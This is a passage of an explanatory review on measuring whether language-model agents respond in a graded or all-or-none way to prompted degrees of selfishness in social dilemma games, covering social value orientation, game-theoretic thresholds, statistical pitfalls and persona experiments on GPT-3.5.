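# How language-model agents respond to prompted degrees of selfishness in social dilemmas

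## Social dilemmas, language-model agents and degrees of selfishness

Economists and psychologists have long studied cooperation by having people play simple games for money. Researchers now put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same games, often after telling each model to be generous, fair-minded, self-interested or ruthless. A model told to be "slightly selfish" might act slightly selfishly, or it might play just as it would if told to be "ruthless" or given no such instruction. A model's response is graded if intermediate degrees of prompted selfishness produce intermediate behaviour, and all-or-none if its behaviour switches from one extreme to the other at some point as the prompted degree increases.

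### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, use the standard payoffs, in which two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 point each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

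In a repeated game, even a purely selfish player can have good reason to cooperate for a while, so cooperation there is an imperfect sign of unselfishness. Over ten rounds, each player earns 30 points if both always cooperate, compared with 10 if both always defect, and a player who defects early may lose the other's cooperation for the rest of the game.

The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. In the version used in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is then doubled and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In a group of four, a player gets back only half of each unit contributed, so each player earns more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do. Yet each player earns 2 units if all four contribute and only 1 if none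 do.

In a common-pool resource game, players harvest something that regrows, such as a forest. Willis and colleagues give a group of four a stock of 16 units. In the first round, a restrained player takes 2 units and an intensive player takes 4. If all four show restraint, the stock recovers fully and each player can take 2 units per round for all 20 rounds. If all four harvest intensively at the start, they empty the stock, so each gets 4 units and nothing afterwards.

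### How a language model plays

A language-model agent is a language model that receives its situation and memory as text and whose output a program carries out as an action in a game or simulation. The text begins with the system prompt, a standing instruction that the experimenter uses to state the agent's role and values. A description of character or values for the model to adopt is called a persona. The rules, the payoffs and the permitted answers follow the system prompt. From the second round on, the program adds a history of what has happened.

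In practice, the parts of a prompt overlap. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) builds each system prompt from a framing of the situation, a treatment block, the payoff lines and a common ending; six framings, four games and two treatments make 48 versions. Even the framing labelled neutral contains a goal, to collect the highest possible total score. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) likewise opens every prompt by telling the agent that its job is to earn more points than the other players. If the same prompt also contains a generous persona, the agent has two conflicting instructions, and its play reflects both. An experimenter who varies only the persona is therefore changing just one of at least two influences on the agent's play.

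Experimenters must also decide what history to send with each call, because the model retains nothing between calls. Slumbers and colleagues found that agents with the full history played badly and sometimes forgot the rules, while agents without it were inconsistent from round to round. They settled on sending a summary of the last round and plans the agents had written.

A model's answer is normally a random draw. For the next piece of text (a token, roughly a word or part of one) the model computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate $i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

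$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. When it is low, a mild preference can look like a fixed habit. Suppose the only possible answers are "cooperate" and "defect", and "cooperate" scores one point higher. The agent then cooperates 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, ran all their main models at both temperatures, whereas Sakai and colleagues used 0.7 for the two older of their three models.

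Some experimenters read the model's action probabilities directly instead of sampling an action. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) take the probabilities of the two permitted actions from the first token of the model's answer and rescale them to sum to one, so that raw values of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. This shows how likely the model is to choose each action at each decision, without hundreds of repeated games. The method works only where the provider exposes the probabilities, and Saponara and colleagues also used only models whose step-by-step reasoning they could switch off.

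Measuring a persona's effect requires a comparison with default behaviour, meaning what the model does in the same game without an assigned persona. For this condition, Sakai and colleagues supply only the rules and objectives of the game, while Ferraz and colleagues also instruct the model not to play a role or adopt values. That instruction is itself mild steering, so defaults from different experiments are not strictly interchangeable.

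### Adjectives, ladders and numbers

A prompt's intensity level is the degree of selfishness or prosociality (concern for others' outcomes) that it states. The simplest way to set it is with contrasting adjectives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model divides $100 between itself and another player, and the system prompt begins "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker"; the default version has no adjective. In one of their tests, Slumbers and colleagues list several traits for each type of player, including "Altruistic" and "Selfless" for cooperative players and "Machiavellian" for selfish ones. Both designs have two levels and a default, which could lie anywhere between them. They can show that the words affect behaviour, but they can't show whether an intermediate level would produce intermediate behaviour.

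A series of graded descriptions can supply the intermediate levels of selfishness. Ferraz and colleagues wrote five, based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to pursue one's own interest at others' expense. The lowest begins "You rarely act in ways that harm others" and the highest "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". The descriptions are clearly ordered, but it is less clear whether they are evenly spaced. To check, Ferraz and colleagues converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and found that neighbouring descriptions were roughly equally far apart. They acknowledge that equal distances in meaning need not produce equal changes in behaviour.

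The third method specifies the degree of a trait with only a number. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) give the model a score in the prompt for each of the Big Five personality traits, such as 30 out of 100 for agreeableness (roughly, being trusting and cooperative). Their scales run to 10, 25, 50 or 100. They tested the method on questionnaires and in conversation rather than in games. Sakai and colleagues use numbers in a game, giving the agent scores from 1 to 5 on the same five traits. They set one trait, such as agreeableness, to 1 or 5 and keep the others at values measured beforehand.

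The argument for using numbers is that nobody can compare the strength of two personas described only in words. A number does make the instruction reproducible, but it does not fix the instruction's meaning, since "30 out of 100" does not determine how many points an agent with that score should give away.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) measures, in degrees, how much weight a person gives to others' payoffs relative to their own. The angle gives a direction on a plane whose horizontal axis is the person's own payoff and whose vertical axis is the other person's. At 0° the person cares only about their own payoff, at 45° they weigh both equally, and below 0° they want the other to have less.

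The usual instrument is the Slider Measure of Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. It has six primary items, each a line of possible allocations between oneself and another person, and the respondent marks the preferred point on each line. With $\bar{A}_s$ for the mean amount allocated to oneself over the six items and $\bar{A}_o$ for the mean amount allocated to the other, the score is

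$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

The subtraction of 50 moves the origin to the centre of the circle on which the items lie. As an example, take a respondent who always picks the most equal allocation available, from the nine options per item that Saponara and colleagues list:

| Item | One end of the line (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Choice (self, other) |
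|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The choices add up to 493 points for the respondent and 448 for the other person, which gives means of 82.17 and 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing the other person's result by the respondent's gives 0.767, which is the tangent of 37.48°.

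Murphy and colleagues divide the scale into four categories:

- competitive, below −12.04°
- individualist, from −12.04° to 22.45°
- prosocial, from 22.45° to 57.15°
- altruist, above 57.15°

The boundaries are midpoints between the scores of ideal types. A perfect altruist, who always maximises the other's payoff, gets the highest possible score, 61.39°. Someone who maximises the joint total scores at most 52.91°, so the boundary between the two types is 57.15°. A perfectly competitive respondent gets the lowest possible score, −16.26°. An experimenter can still write any angle into a prompt, and Slumbers and colleagues went as low as −30° in some runs.

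People with different motives can also have nearly the same angle. The respondent in the table cares about equality, but someone who cares only about the joint total scores between 37.09° and 52.91°, and so can score within a degree of that respondent. Among people, the angle predicts play only modestly. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the measure and then play a single prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239. An agent whose cooperation closely tracked its assigned angle would therefore show a stronger relationship between the two than people did.

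Experimenters have turned the SVO measure into a prompt in two ways. Slumbers and colleagues explain SVO, list the four categories with their boundaries, and give the player's own angle, for example 30°. Saponara and colleagues instead supply a record of past choices. Their system prompt lists the nine options for each of the six items, follows each item with a line such as "You chose (85, 85)", and ends with an instruction to act accordingly in other tasks. The record distinguishes a preference for equality from a preference for large totals, which the angle does not. Both prompts also include category names. Slumbers and colleagues print them beside the boundaries, and Saponara and colleagues close the record with the resulting angle and its label. If an agent then behaves prosocially, the prompt alone does not show whether it used the detailed information or only the word "prosocial".

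### Intensity and prevalence

All five methods change how strongly a given agent's prompt states a value. Willis and colleagues instead vary prevalence, the share of agents in a population that have a certain persona or value. They ask models for strategies under a Selfish or a Collective attitude, have the same models turn the strategies into code, and mix the resulting programs in every proportion in groups of 4 to 256. Each attitude has four synonyms (those for Selfish include "opportunistic" and "self-interested"). The synonyms are used to average out the quirks of single words, and none is meant to be stronger than another.

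A population that mixes selfish and cooperative agents can have the same average cooperation rate as one in which every agent is partly selfish, but the payoffs can be distributed very differently. Suppose ten agents meet in pairs in the prisoner's dilemma. In one population, five agents always cooperate and five always defect. In the other, all ten cooperate at random half the time. The cooperation rate is 50% in both, but in the mixed population a defector earns about 3.2 points per meeting and a cooperator about 1.3, while in the uniform population each agent's expected score is 2.25.

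### Why experimenters want a dial

One reason to prompt agents with different degrees of selfishness is to vary their values separately from the rules of the game. Experimenters can't set the values of human volunteers, and assembling a group with a chosen mixture of values is slow and expensive. With language models, they can edit the prompt instead. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), for example, tests all nine pairings of collective, neutral and selfish system prompts, with 100 games for each. It runs the whole set twice, once without naming the opponent and once giving each model its own name as the opponent's, although no model actually plays against itself. Willis and colleagues combine their two attitudes with three games and several group sizes. Such designs can show whether a bad outcome comes from the agents or from the incentives, and such designs need only a few settings that reliably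 differ.

The other reason is to reproduce human variety, which requires the intermediate settings to work. Saponara and colleagues note that language models often give less varied answers than people do, so they prompt a model with 56 choice profiles from a human sample and weight the results by how common each profile was. People do vary on this scale. Over several sessions and measures, Murphy and colleagues classed about 59% of their participants as prosocial and 35% as individualist, with considerable spread inside each category. If a model can only act completely selfless or completely selfish, an experimenter can still mix the two until the average matches the human one, but the individual agents will not resemble the people in the sample.

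## How to tell a graded response from an all-or-none one

In these games, experimenters may measure the probability that an agent makes a particular choice, the amount it chooses, or the result for the whole group. A more selfish prompt can change one of these gradually while another jumps or stays the same, so anyone who calls a response graded needs to specify which measure they mean.

### Probability, amount and group outcome

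A player in a prisoner's dilemma must either cooperate or defect, so only the probability of cooperating can change gradually. A model that cooperates in 90%, 60% and 20% of games at three successive levels of prompted selfishness has a graded response.

In other games, the player chooses an amount. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split $100. The answer must be a whole number of dollars, so there are 101 possible answers. Suppose one model gives away $50, $30 and $10 as the prompt becomes more selfish, while another gives $50 in 100%, 60% and 20% of games and nothing in the rest. Both give the same average amount under each prompt, but the second model never makes a moderately selfish split.

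The group outcome depends on the rules of the game as well as on the players. When a pot doubles before the players share it, each unit contributed adds one unit to the group's total, so a drop in contributions lowers the total by the same amount. But when players harvest a renewable stock, they can gradually take more with little effect until the stock no longer recovers. A group's total can also decline gradually even if every member contributes either everything or nothing, as long as each switches at a different intensity level.

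### Why a consistent agent can switch abruptly

A sudden switch in behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignored the intermediate prompts. An agent that follows them perfectly can still switch all at once, as a calculation for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates. (The numbers here are a worked example, not an experimental result.)

Suppose the agent has a social value orientation of θ degrees and values each outcome at cos θ × its own payoff + sin θ × the other player's payoff. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that the other player cooperates.

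If the agent cooperates, it expects $3p$ points for itself. The other player gets 3 points with probability $p$ and 5 otherwise, which averages $5 - 2p$. If the agent defects, it expects $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ for itself, and the other player expects $1 - p$. Cooperating therefore costs the agent $1 + p$ points and gives the other player $4 - p$ more. It is the better choice when

$$(4-p)\sin\theta > (1+p)\cos\theta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \tan\theta > \frac{1+p}{4-p}$$

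An agent that is certain the other will defect ($p = 0$) cooperates once tan θ exceeds 1/4 (θ = 14.0°). If it is certain the other will cooperate ($p = 1$), the threshold is 2/3 (33.7°), and if it considers both equally likely, 3/7 (23.2°). If its belief stays fixed while an experimenter raises the angle one degree at a time, the agent will defect at every angle below the threshold and cooperate at every angle above it, even though its preference changes continuously.

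*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives the same cut-offs in general form. It defines the agent's utility as its own payoff plus α times the other's, so α equals tan θ. Let $T$ be the payoff for a lone defector, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for a lone cooperator. The two extreme cut-offs are $(P-S)/(T-P)$ and $(T-R)/(R-S)$, which equal 1/4 and 2/3 for the payoffs used here.

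A more trusting agent needs a higher angle before it cooperates, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. An agent at 20° cooperates only if it thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is below about a third. A selfish persona may change what the agent expects of others as well as how much it cares about them, so a change in cooperation could come from either. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by telling the agent what the other player will do, or by asking what it expects.

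The even-odds threshold of 23.2° is less than one degree from 22.45°, where the standard SVO categories change from individualist to prosocial. A model that starts to cooperate somewhere between 20° and 25° may therefore have weighed the payoffs or responded to the category name. Changing the payoffs would help to separate these explanations, because it moves the payoff threshold but not the category boundary.

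Letting the agent choose an amount doesn't necessarily remove the jump. In the dictator game, an agent with the same kind of utility keeps all $100 below 45° and gives it all away above 45°, because each dollar transferred takes one dollar from the agent and gives one to the recipient. An agent that puts constant weights on the two payoffs therefore has no reason to give exactly $30, except at exactly 45°, where every split is equally good. An agent that reliably gives $30 might care about equality, or it might value its own first dollars more than its last.

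### The selfishness level of a game

The threshold depends on the game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) makes this dependence precise by adding to each player's payoff a fraction α of all players' total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which a social optimum, an outcome with the highest total payoff, becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own action. It is a property of the game, not of a player or a prompt.

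For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is the social optimum, with a total of 6. A player who defects from it gains 2 points and reduces the total to 5, a loss of 1. Apt and Schäfer call the ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss the appeal factor. Here it is 2/1, so the selfishness level is 2. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give the formula $(T-R)/(2R-T)$ for two-player dilemmas in which a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the result is also 2.

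This agrees with the 33.7° found above. With α = 2, the player values an outcome at own + 2 × (own + other), or 3 × own + 2 × other. The other's payoff therefore has 2/3 the weight of the player's own, and 2/3 is the tangent of 33.7°. The selfishness level matches the threshold for $p = 1$ because it concerns a player deciding whether to abandon mutual cooperation.

Apt and Schäfer also give conversions to three other formulas for the same preference, so a weight stated in a prompt means little without its formula. The α of 2 becomes 0.4 if the weights on the player's own payoff and the other player's payoff add up to one, 0.67 if the player weighs its own payoff against the total, and 0.8 if it weighs it against the average.

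A persona generous enough to sustain cooperation in one game may not be generous enough in another. For public goods games, Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level is $(1 - c/n)/(c - 1)$, where $c$ multiplies the pot and $n$ is the number of players. If the pot doubles, the level is 0.5 for a group of 4 and 0.99 for a group of 256. This means a player must give each other person's payoff at least a third of the weight of their own in the small group, and nearly half in the large one. A model that contributes in a group of 4 but stops in a group of 256 may therefore be applying the same persona consistently.

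Roesch and colleagues show that reaching the selfishness level in a prisoner's dilemma removes the conflict completely only if $P \le T - R$; otherwise, mutual defection can also be stable. The standard payoffs meet this condition, with $P = 1$ and $T - R = 2$. Payoffs of $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 2$ and $S = 0$ do not. With these, the threshold is 18.4° for an agent that expects cooperation and 45° for one that expects defection, so two agents at 30° could settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending only on what they expect. Hashidate proves that two such equilibria can coexist when the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to exploit. The group outcome can then jump even if the persona stays the same.

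### How random error turns a step into a curve

So far the agent has always chosen the better option, but sampling in models and mistakes in people both add error. Economists often describe such error with a logit rule, which has the same form as the temperature formula for tokens: a larger advantage makes an option more likely but not certain. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, the rule is

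$$\Pr(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda D}}, \qquad D = (4-p)\sin\theta - (1+p)\cos\theta$$

Here $D$ is the advantage of cooperating, calculated as above, and λ measures how sharply the agent responds to it. At λ = 0 the agent cooperates with probability 1/2, and as λ grows the curve approaches the original step. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) makes the same contrast for changes in payoffs, where a small change can reverse the best response while the logit probabilities change smoothly.

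The following example uses $p = 1/2$, which puts the threshold at 23.2°:

| Angle | Advantage of cooperating | No error | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.50 | 0% | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 15° | −0.54 | 0% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 30° | 0.45 | 100% | 98.9% | 61% |
| 45° | 1.41 | 100% | over 99.9% | 80% |

All three agents have the same preference at each angle. With λ = 10, an experimenter who tests these four angles would see an all-or-none response. With λ = 1, the response is graded in probability because one model cooperates at intermediate rates, but those rates come from the error, not from any moderate action.

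Researchers shouldn't read much into λ itself, because the estimate depends on the sampling temperature, and multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the estimate by ten (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*). Rerunning an experiment at a lower temperature is an easy way to find out how much of a slope comes from sampling. Separating the weight on others from the error takes more data, and some statistical models estimate both together from choices over many payoffs.

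Two players can produce a smooth curve even without error. In the standard game, if both have the same known α between 1/4 and 2/3, Hashidate's formula gives an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability $(4\alpha - 1)/(1 + \alpha)$. This probability rises from 0 at 14.0° to 1 at 33.7°. Each player is indifferent between its two actions and randomises at the rate that keeps the other indifferent. Language models may not randomise this precisely, but the possibility makes a smooth curve from two interacting agents weaker evidence of a graded response than one from an agent facing a fixed opponent.

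### How averaging creates a false gradient

Averages over several models cause a more basic problem. Imagine ten models and five levels of prompted selfishness. Every model divides money fairly until it reaches its own switching level, and never divides it fairly from that level on. The models are invented, and the table gives the percentage of fair divisions:

| Models | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
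|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that switch at level 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four that switch at level 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two that switch at level 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two that switch at level 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All ten (pooled curve) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The pooled curve declines steadily, although no model responds at an intermediate rate. Ten models that each divided money fairly 100%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the time at successive levels of prompted selfishness would produce the same curve.

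Common statistics don't distinguish a graded response from an all-or-none one. The correlation between the level and the pooled percentage is −0.99, but a single model that switches at level 3 also has a correlation of −0.87, because a step declines quite consistently with the level. A logistic curve, the S-shape of the logit rule, also fits the pooled data well. The best fit predicts 97, 83, 45, 12 and 2%, within 8 points of every value. If a researcher fits the same curve to one of the step-like models, the fit keeps improving as the slope increases without limit, so the software either fails or reports a very large slope. A logistic fit can therefore describe a gradual response, a sudden switch or a mixture of sudden switches.

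Models differ enough in how often they cooperate that an average across them can mislead. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, through a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. With no selfish or prosocial persona, five models cooperated in every round of every run, five averaged between 73% and 95%, one cooperated 7% of the time and one never cooperated. The average across all twelve was 78%, far above the rates of the two least cooperative models. When Bin Tareaf assigned a self-interested persona, cooperation fell from 100% to zero in two of the models. That is the largest possible drop, but this comparison doesn't test intermediate levels of selfishness.

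### Checks on individual models

Plotting each model separately avoids pooling across models, but a single model's curve can still combine results from different prompts. If an experimenter uses ten wordings for each intensity level, one model may switch at level 2 with some wordings and at level 4 with others, and its average will look like the pooled curve above. The same can happen with different game framings or opponents. The plot therefore needs to show the results for each exact prompt, with enough repetitions to estimate a rate.

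Testing different wordings is still necessary, because a result from one prompt may depend on details unrelated to selfishness. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model and 40 in another. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that reframing the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses neutral variations of the prompt in the dictator game for this reason. A graded response is more convincing if the order of the levels stays the same across such changes, even if the exact rates differ.

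Experimenters should also count invalid answers before they interpret a flat line. In the first release of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's work, a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply made some models return nothing, and the program silently substituted a fixed action. They later had to withdraw one model's entire profile. In an experiment on selfishness, the same fault could make it look as if a model's persona had no effect.

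Continuous actions let a researcher distinguish a model that always gives $30 from one that alternates between $50 and nothing. Both patterns can have the same average, so the researcher needs the full distribution of gifts at each level of prompted selfishness. An agent with constant weights will still go to one extreme or the other when its actions are continuous.

When the action has to be binary, varying the game can reveal a gradual change in preference that a single game would hide. Bin Tareaf did something similar with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split and both normally get nothing if the other rejects it. He gave each model nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each offer. This showed where each model started accepting, which an overall rejection rate would not. In a variant where rejecting paid 40 points, one model rejected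 offers up to 37 almost every time and accepted 40 and above, as the payoffs required. Another switched from rejecting to accepting between 30 and 33, and a third accepted everything.

The same method could test a persona's intensity by raising the temptation payoff from 3 while keeping the other payoffs fixed. An agent that follows the utility rule exactly and is certain the other player will cooperate starts to defect when the temptation passes 3.5 points at 10°, 4.1 at 20°, 4.7 at 30° and 5.5 at 40°. In the standard game, where the temptation is 5, this agent switches just once, between 30° and 40°, even though its switching point rises steadily with the angle. A model that responds only to the words "selfish" and "prosocial" should have only two switching points, one for each word.

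### Testing for two peaks

Researchers with many observations at one intensity level can test whether the observations form one cluster or two, usually with the dip test from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). The test uses the distribution function, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. The dip is the largest gap between the observed function and the closest one that a single-peaked distribution could have. A large dip is evidence for at least two peaks, such as one at fair gifts and another at selfish ones.

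The dip test is of no use for raw cooperate-or-defect choices, because coding them as 1 and 0 gives the data two peaks by construction. Mächler notes in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that the dip reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the values are 0 and half are 1. A model that cooperates at random half the time produces such data, although its probability of cooperating may change gradually with the prompted degree of selfishness. In the manual for his software, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the four values 0, 0, 1, 1 are enough to give a p-value of zero.

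Suitable data include amounts, action probabilities and cooperation rates for whole runs. Rates from repeated games need some care, because two agents that retaliate can end up in mutual cooperation in one run and mutual defection in the next. The distribution of rates then has two peaks because of the history of play, not the persona.

A non-significant dip test is weak evidence for gradation, since the test often misses real clusters. In an example from Maechler and Ringach's manual, it usually fails to detect two groups of 50 values whose centres are three standard deviations apart. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that, in simulations with 15,500 values in each group, the test reliably detects the groups only when they are at least about 2.4 to 2.5 standard deviations apart. Ten models at one intensity level are far too few to detect anything but an extreme split.

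An alternative, the bimodality coefficient, combines a distribution's skewness (its lopsidedness) with its kurtosis (roughly, the weight of its tails). Values above 0.555 suggest two peaks. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a lopsided distribution with one obvious peak that scored higher than a similar distribution with two. Gifts under a strongly selfish prompt could easily have that shape, with most at zero and a few larger. Pfister and colleagues recommend using both measures and looking at the distribution itself if the results conflict.

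### Comparing a step with a slope

Two peaks at one level still don't show how behaviour changes from one level to the next. To find out, a researcher can fit two descriptions to each model's data: a step, with one rate before the switching level and another after it, and a slope, with a rate that changes gradually. The better description is the one that predicts new runs more accurately, preferably runs with wordings not used in the fit. A flat line is also worth including, because in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, one constant bluffing rate per model predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium-based rules they tried.

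Five levels are often too few to tell a graded response from an all-or-none one. If a model cooperates 95% of the time at level 2 and 5% at level 3, its cooperation rate may drop suddenly between them, or it may fall steeply but gradually. Distinguishing the two requires more levels in that interval, which are easier to create with angles or numbers than with adjectives. If only the number in the prompt changes and the rate passes through 80%, 50% and 20% at the added levels, the response is graded over that range, however narrow. If the rate stays near 95% and then drops to 5% between neighbouring values, the response is all-or-none for practical purposes, even if the model's underlying preference changes smoothly.

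## Selfish and cooperative personas in the prisoner's dilemma

*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), first released in 2023, reports one of the earliest tests of selfish personas in the prisoner's dilemma. Its results come from three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, but the design is still useful because it varies both the persona and the partner's behaviour.

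### Five groups of players

Phelps and Russell wrote three descriptions for each of four types of player. Examples include a "ruthless equities trader" (competitive), a "cunning strategist" (selfish), a "selfless philanthropist" (altruistic) and a "diplomatic negotiator" (cooperative). A control group received "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" or no description. Phelps and Russell left the system prompt empty and sent each description, like the rules of the game, as a user message.

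They combined each of the 15 prompts with 30 random sets of formatting details, such as capital letters, the names of the two choices and the order in which they appeared. Each of the resulting 450 simulated participants played six-round games against four scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two that played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. One of these two opened with cooperation and the other with defection. The payoffs were $7 for a lone defector, $5 each for mutual cooperation, $3 each for mutual defection and nothing for a lone cooperator. The participants also played a dictator game with five possible gifts.

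| Group | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

None of the prompts stated a degree of selfishness, although the results look like a five-step scale. The groups are categories, rather like the four categories of social value orientation, and their descriptions differ in more than values. An equities trader and a philanthropist, for example, have different jobs and presumably different ideas of what a sum of money is for. In the prisoner's dilemma, the control group was 6 percentage points below the cooperative group and 15 above the selfish one, but in the dictator game it was closer to the selfish group, so it can't be treated as a midpoint.

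The control group's average gift of 18% is also misleading, because no agent could have given that amount. The smallest possible gift above zero was 25%. Across all groups, most gifts were either nothing or $2, half the money. If the control agents had chosen only between those two, an average of 18% would mean that 36% gave half and the rest gave nothing.

Some games are missing from these averages because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. Each group was meant to play 6,480 prisoner's dilemma games. About 96% of the cooperative group's games produced a valid result, but only 86% of the competitive group's and 85% of the control group's did. The gap between the cooperative and competitive groups is too large for the missing games to explain all of it, but the 6-point gap between the cooperative and control groups is less certain.

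### How the partner changes the cooperation rate

In a repeated game, an agent's cooperation rate depends on its partner's moves as well as its persona. The table gives the rates that four invented agents would have over ten rounds:

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, cooperating first | 100% | 100% | 10% |
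| Tit-for-tat, defecting first | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat, cooperating first and forgiving a third of defections | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a persona makes only the agent's first move more hostile, the agent cooperates one fewer time in ten moves with a partner that always cooperates or always defects. It cooperates five fewer times with the tit-for-tat partner, because the two players then take turns defecting. A persona that only makes the agent more forgiving has no effect until the partner defects. These two changes can also cancel out. An agent that defects first and then forgives one defection in nine cooperates 10% of the time with a constant defector, like the first agent in the table.

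Experimenters can avoid some of this ambiguity by reporting the first move, retaliation and forgiveness separately. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports separate rates of retaliation and forgiveness in ten-round games. The experiment changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompt.

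Phelps and Russell report the effect of the partner as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of cooperating were with the tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation than with the partner that always defected. (The figures are the reciprocals of the published ratios.)

| Group | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 |
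|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Cooperative | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Control | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Selfish | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With a ratio of 6.8, an agent that cooperated 30% of the time with the constant defector would cooperate about 75% of the time with the other partner. The three smallest ratios (1.2, 1.3 and 1.5) are not significant at the strict threshold that Phelps and Russell used. In every version, cooperative agents responded most to their partner and competitive agents least, so the persona affected how strongly an agent responded as well as how often it cooperated overall.

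Phelps and Russell predicted that altruistic agents would cooperate with everyone. Only the November version came close, with altruistic agents cooperating at least 75% of the time with every partner. In the June version, their cooperation depended on the partner almost as much as that of the cooperative agents. In the dictator game, altruistic agents did not give significantly more than cooperative ones in any version.

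Selfish agents cooperated 41% of the time, although they were predicted to cooperate minimally with every partner. This rate could still be consistent with selfishness, because cooperating can earn a player more in a repeated game. Against the tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation, cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32, while constant defection earns $22. Against the tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection, the same plan earns $27 instead of $18. A selfish player who knew every partner's strategy would follow this plan with both tit-for-tat partners and always defect against the other two, for an overall cooperation rate of 42%.

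The selfish agents came within a point of that rate, but apparently by accident. In the March and June versions, they cooperated more with the constant cooperator than with the constant defector, although defecting pays more against both. Like the other four groups, they also treated the tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection much like the constant defector in all three versions, although it was worth cooperating with. In the June version, selfish agents did cooperate more with the tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation than with the constant cooperator, which fits a selfish strategy because the constant cooperator never punished defection. The other versions showed no such difference.

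### Descriptions between selfish and cooperative

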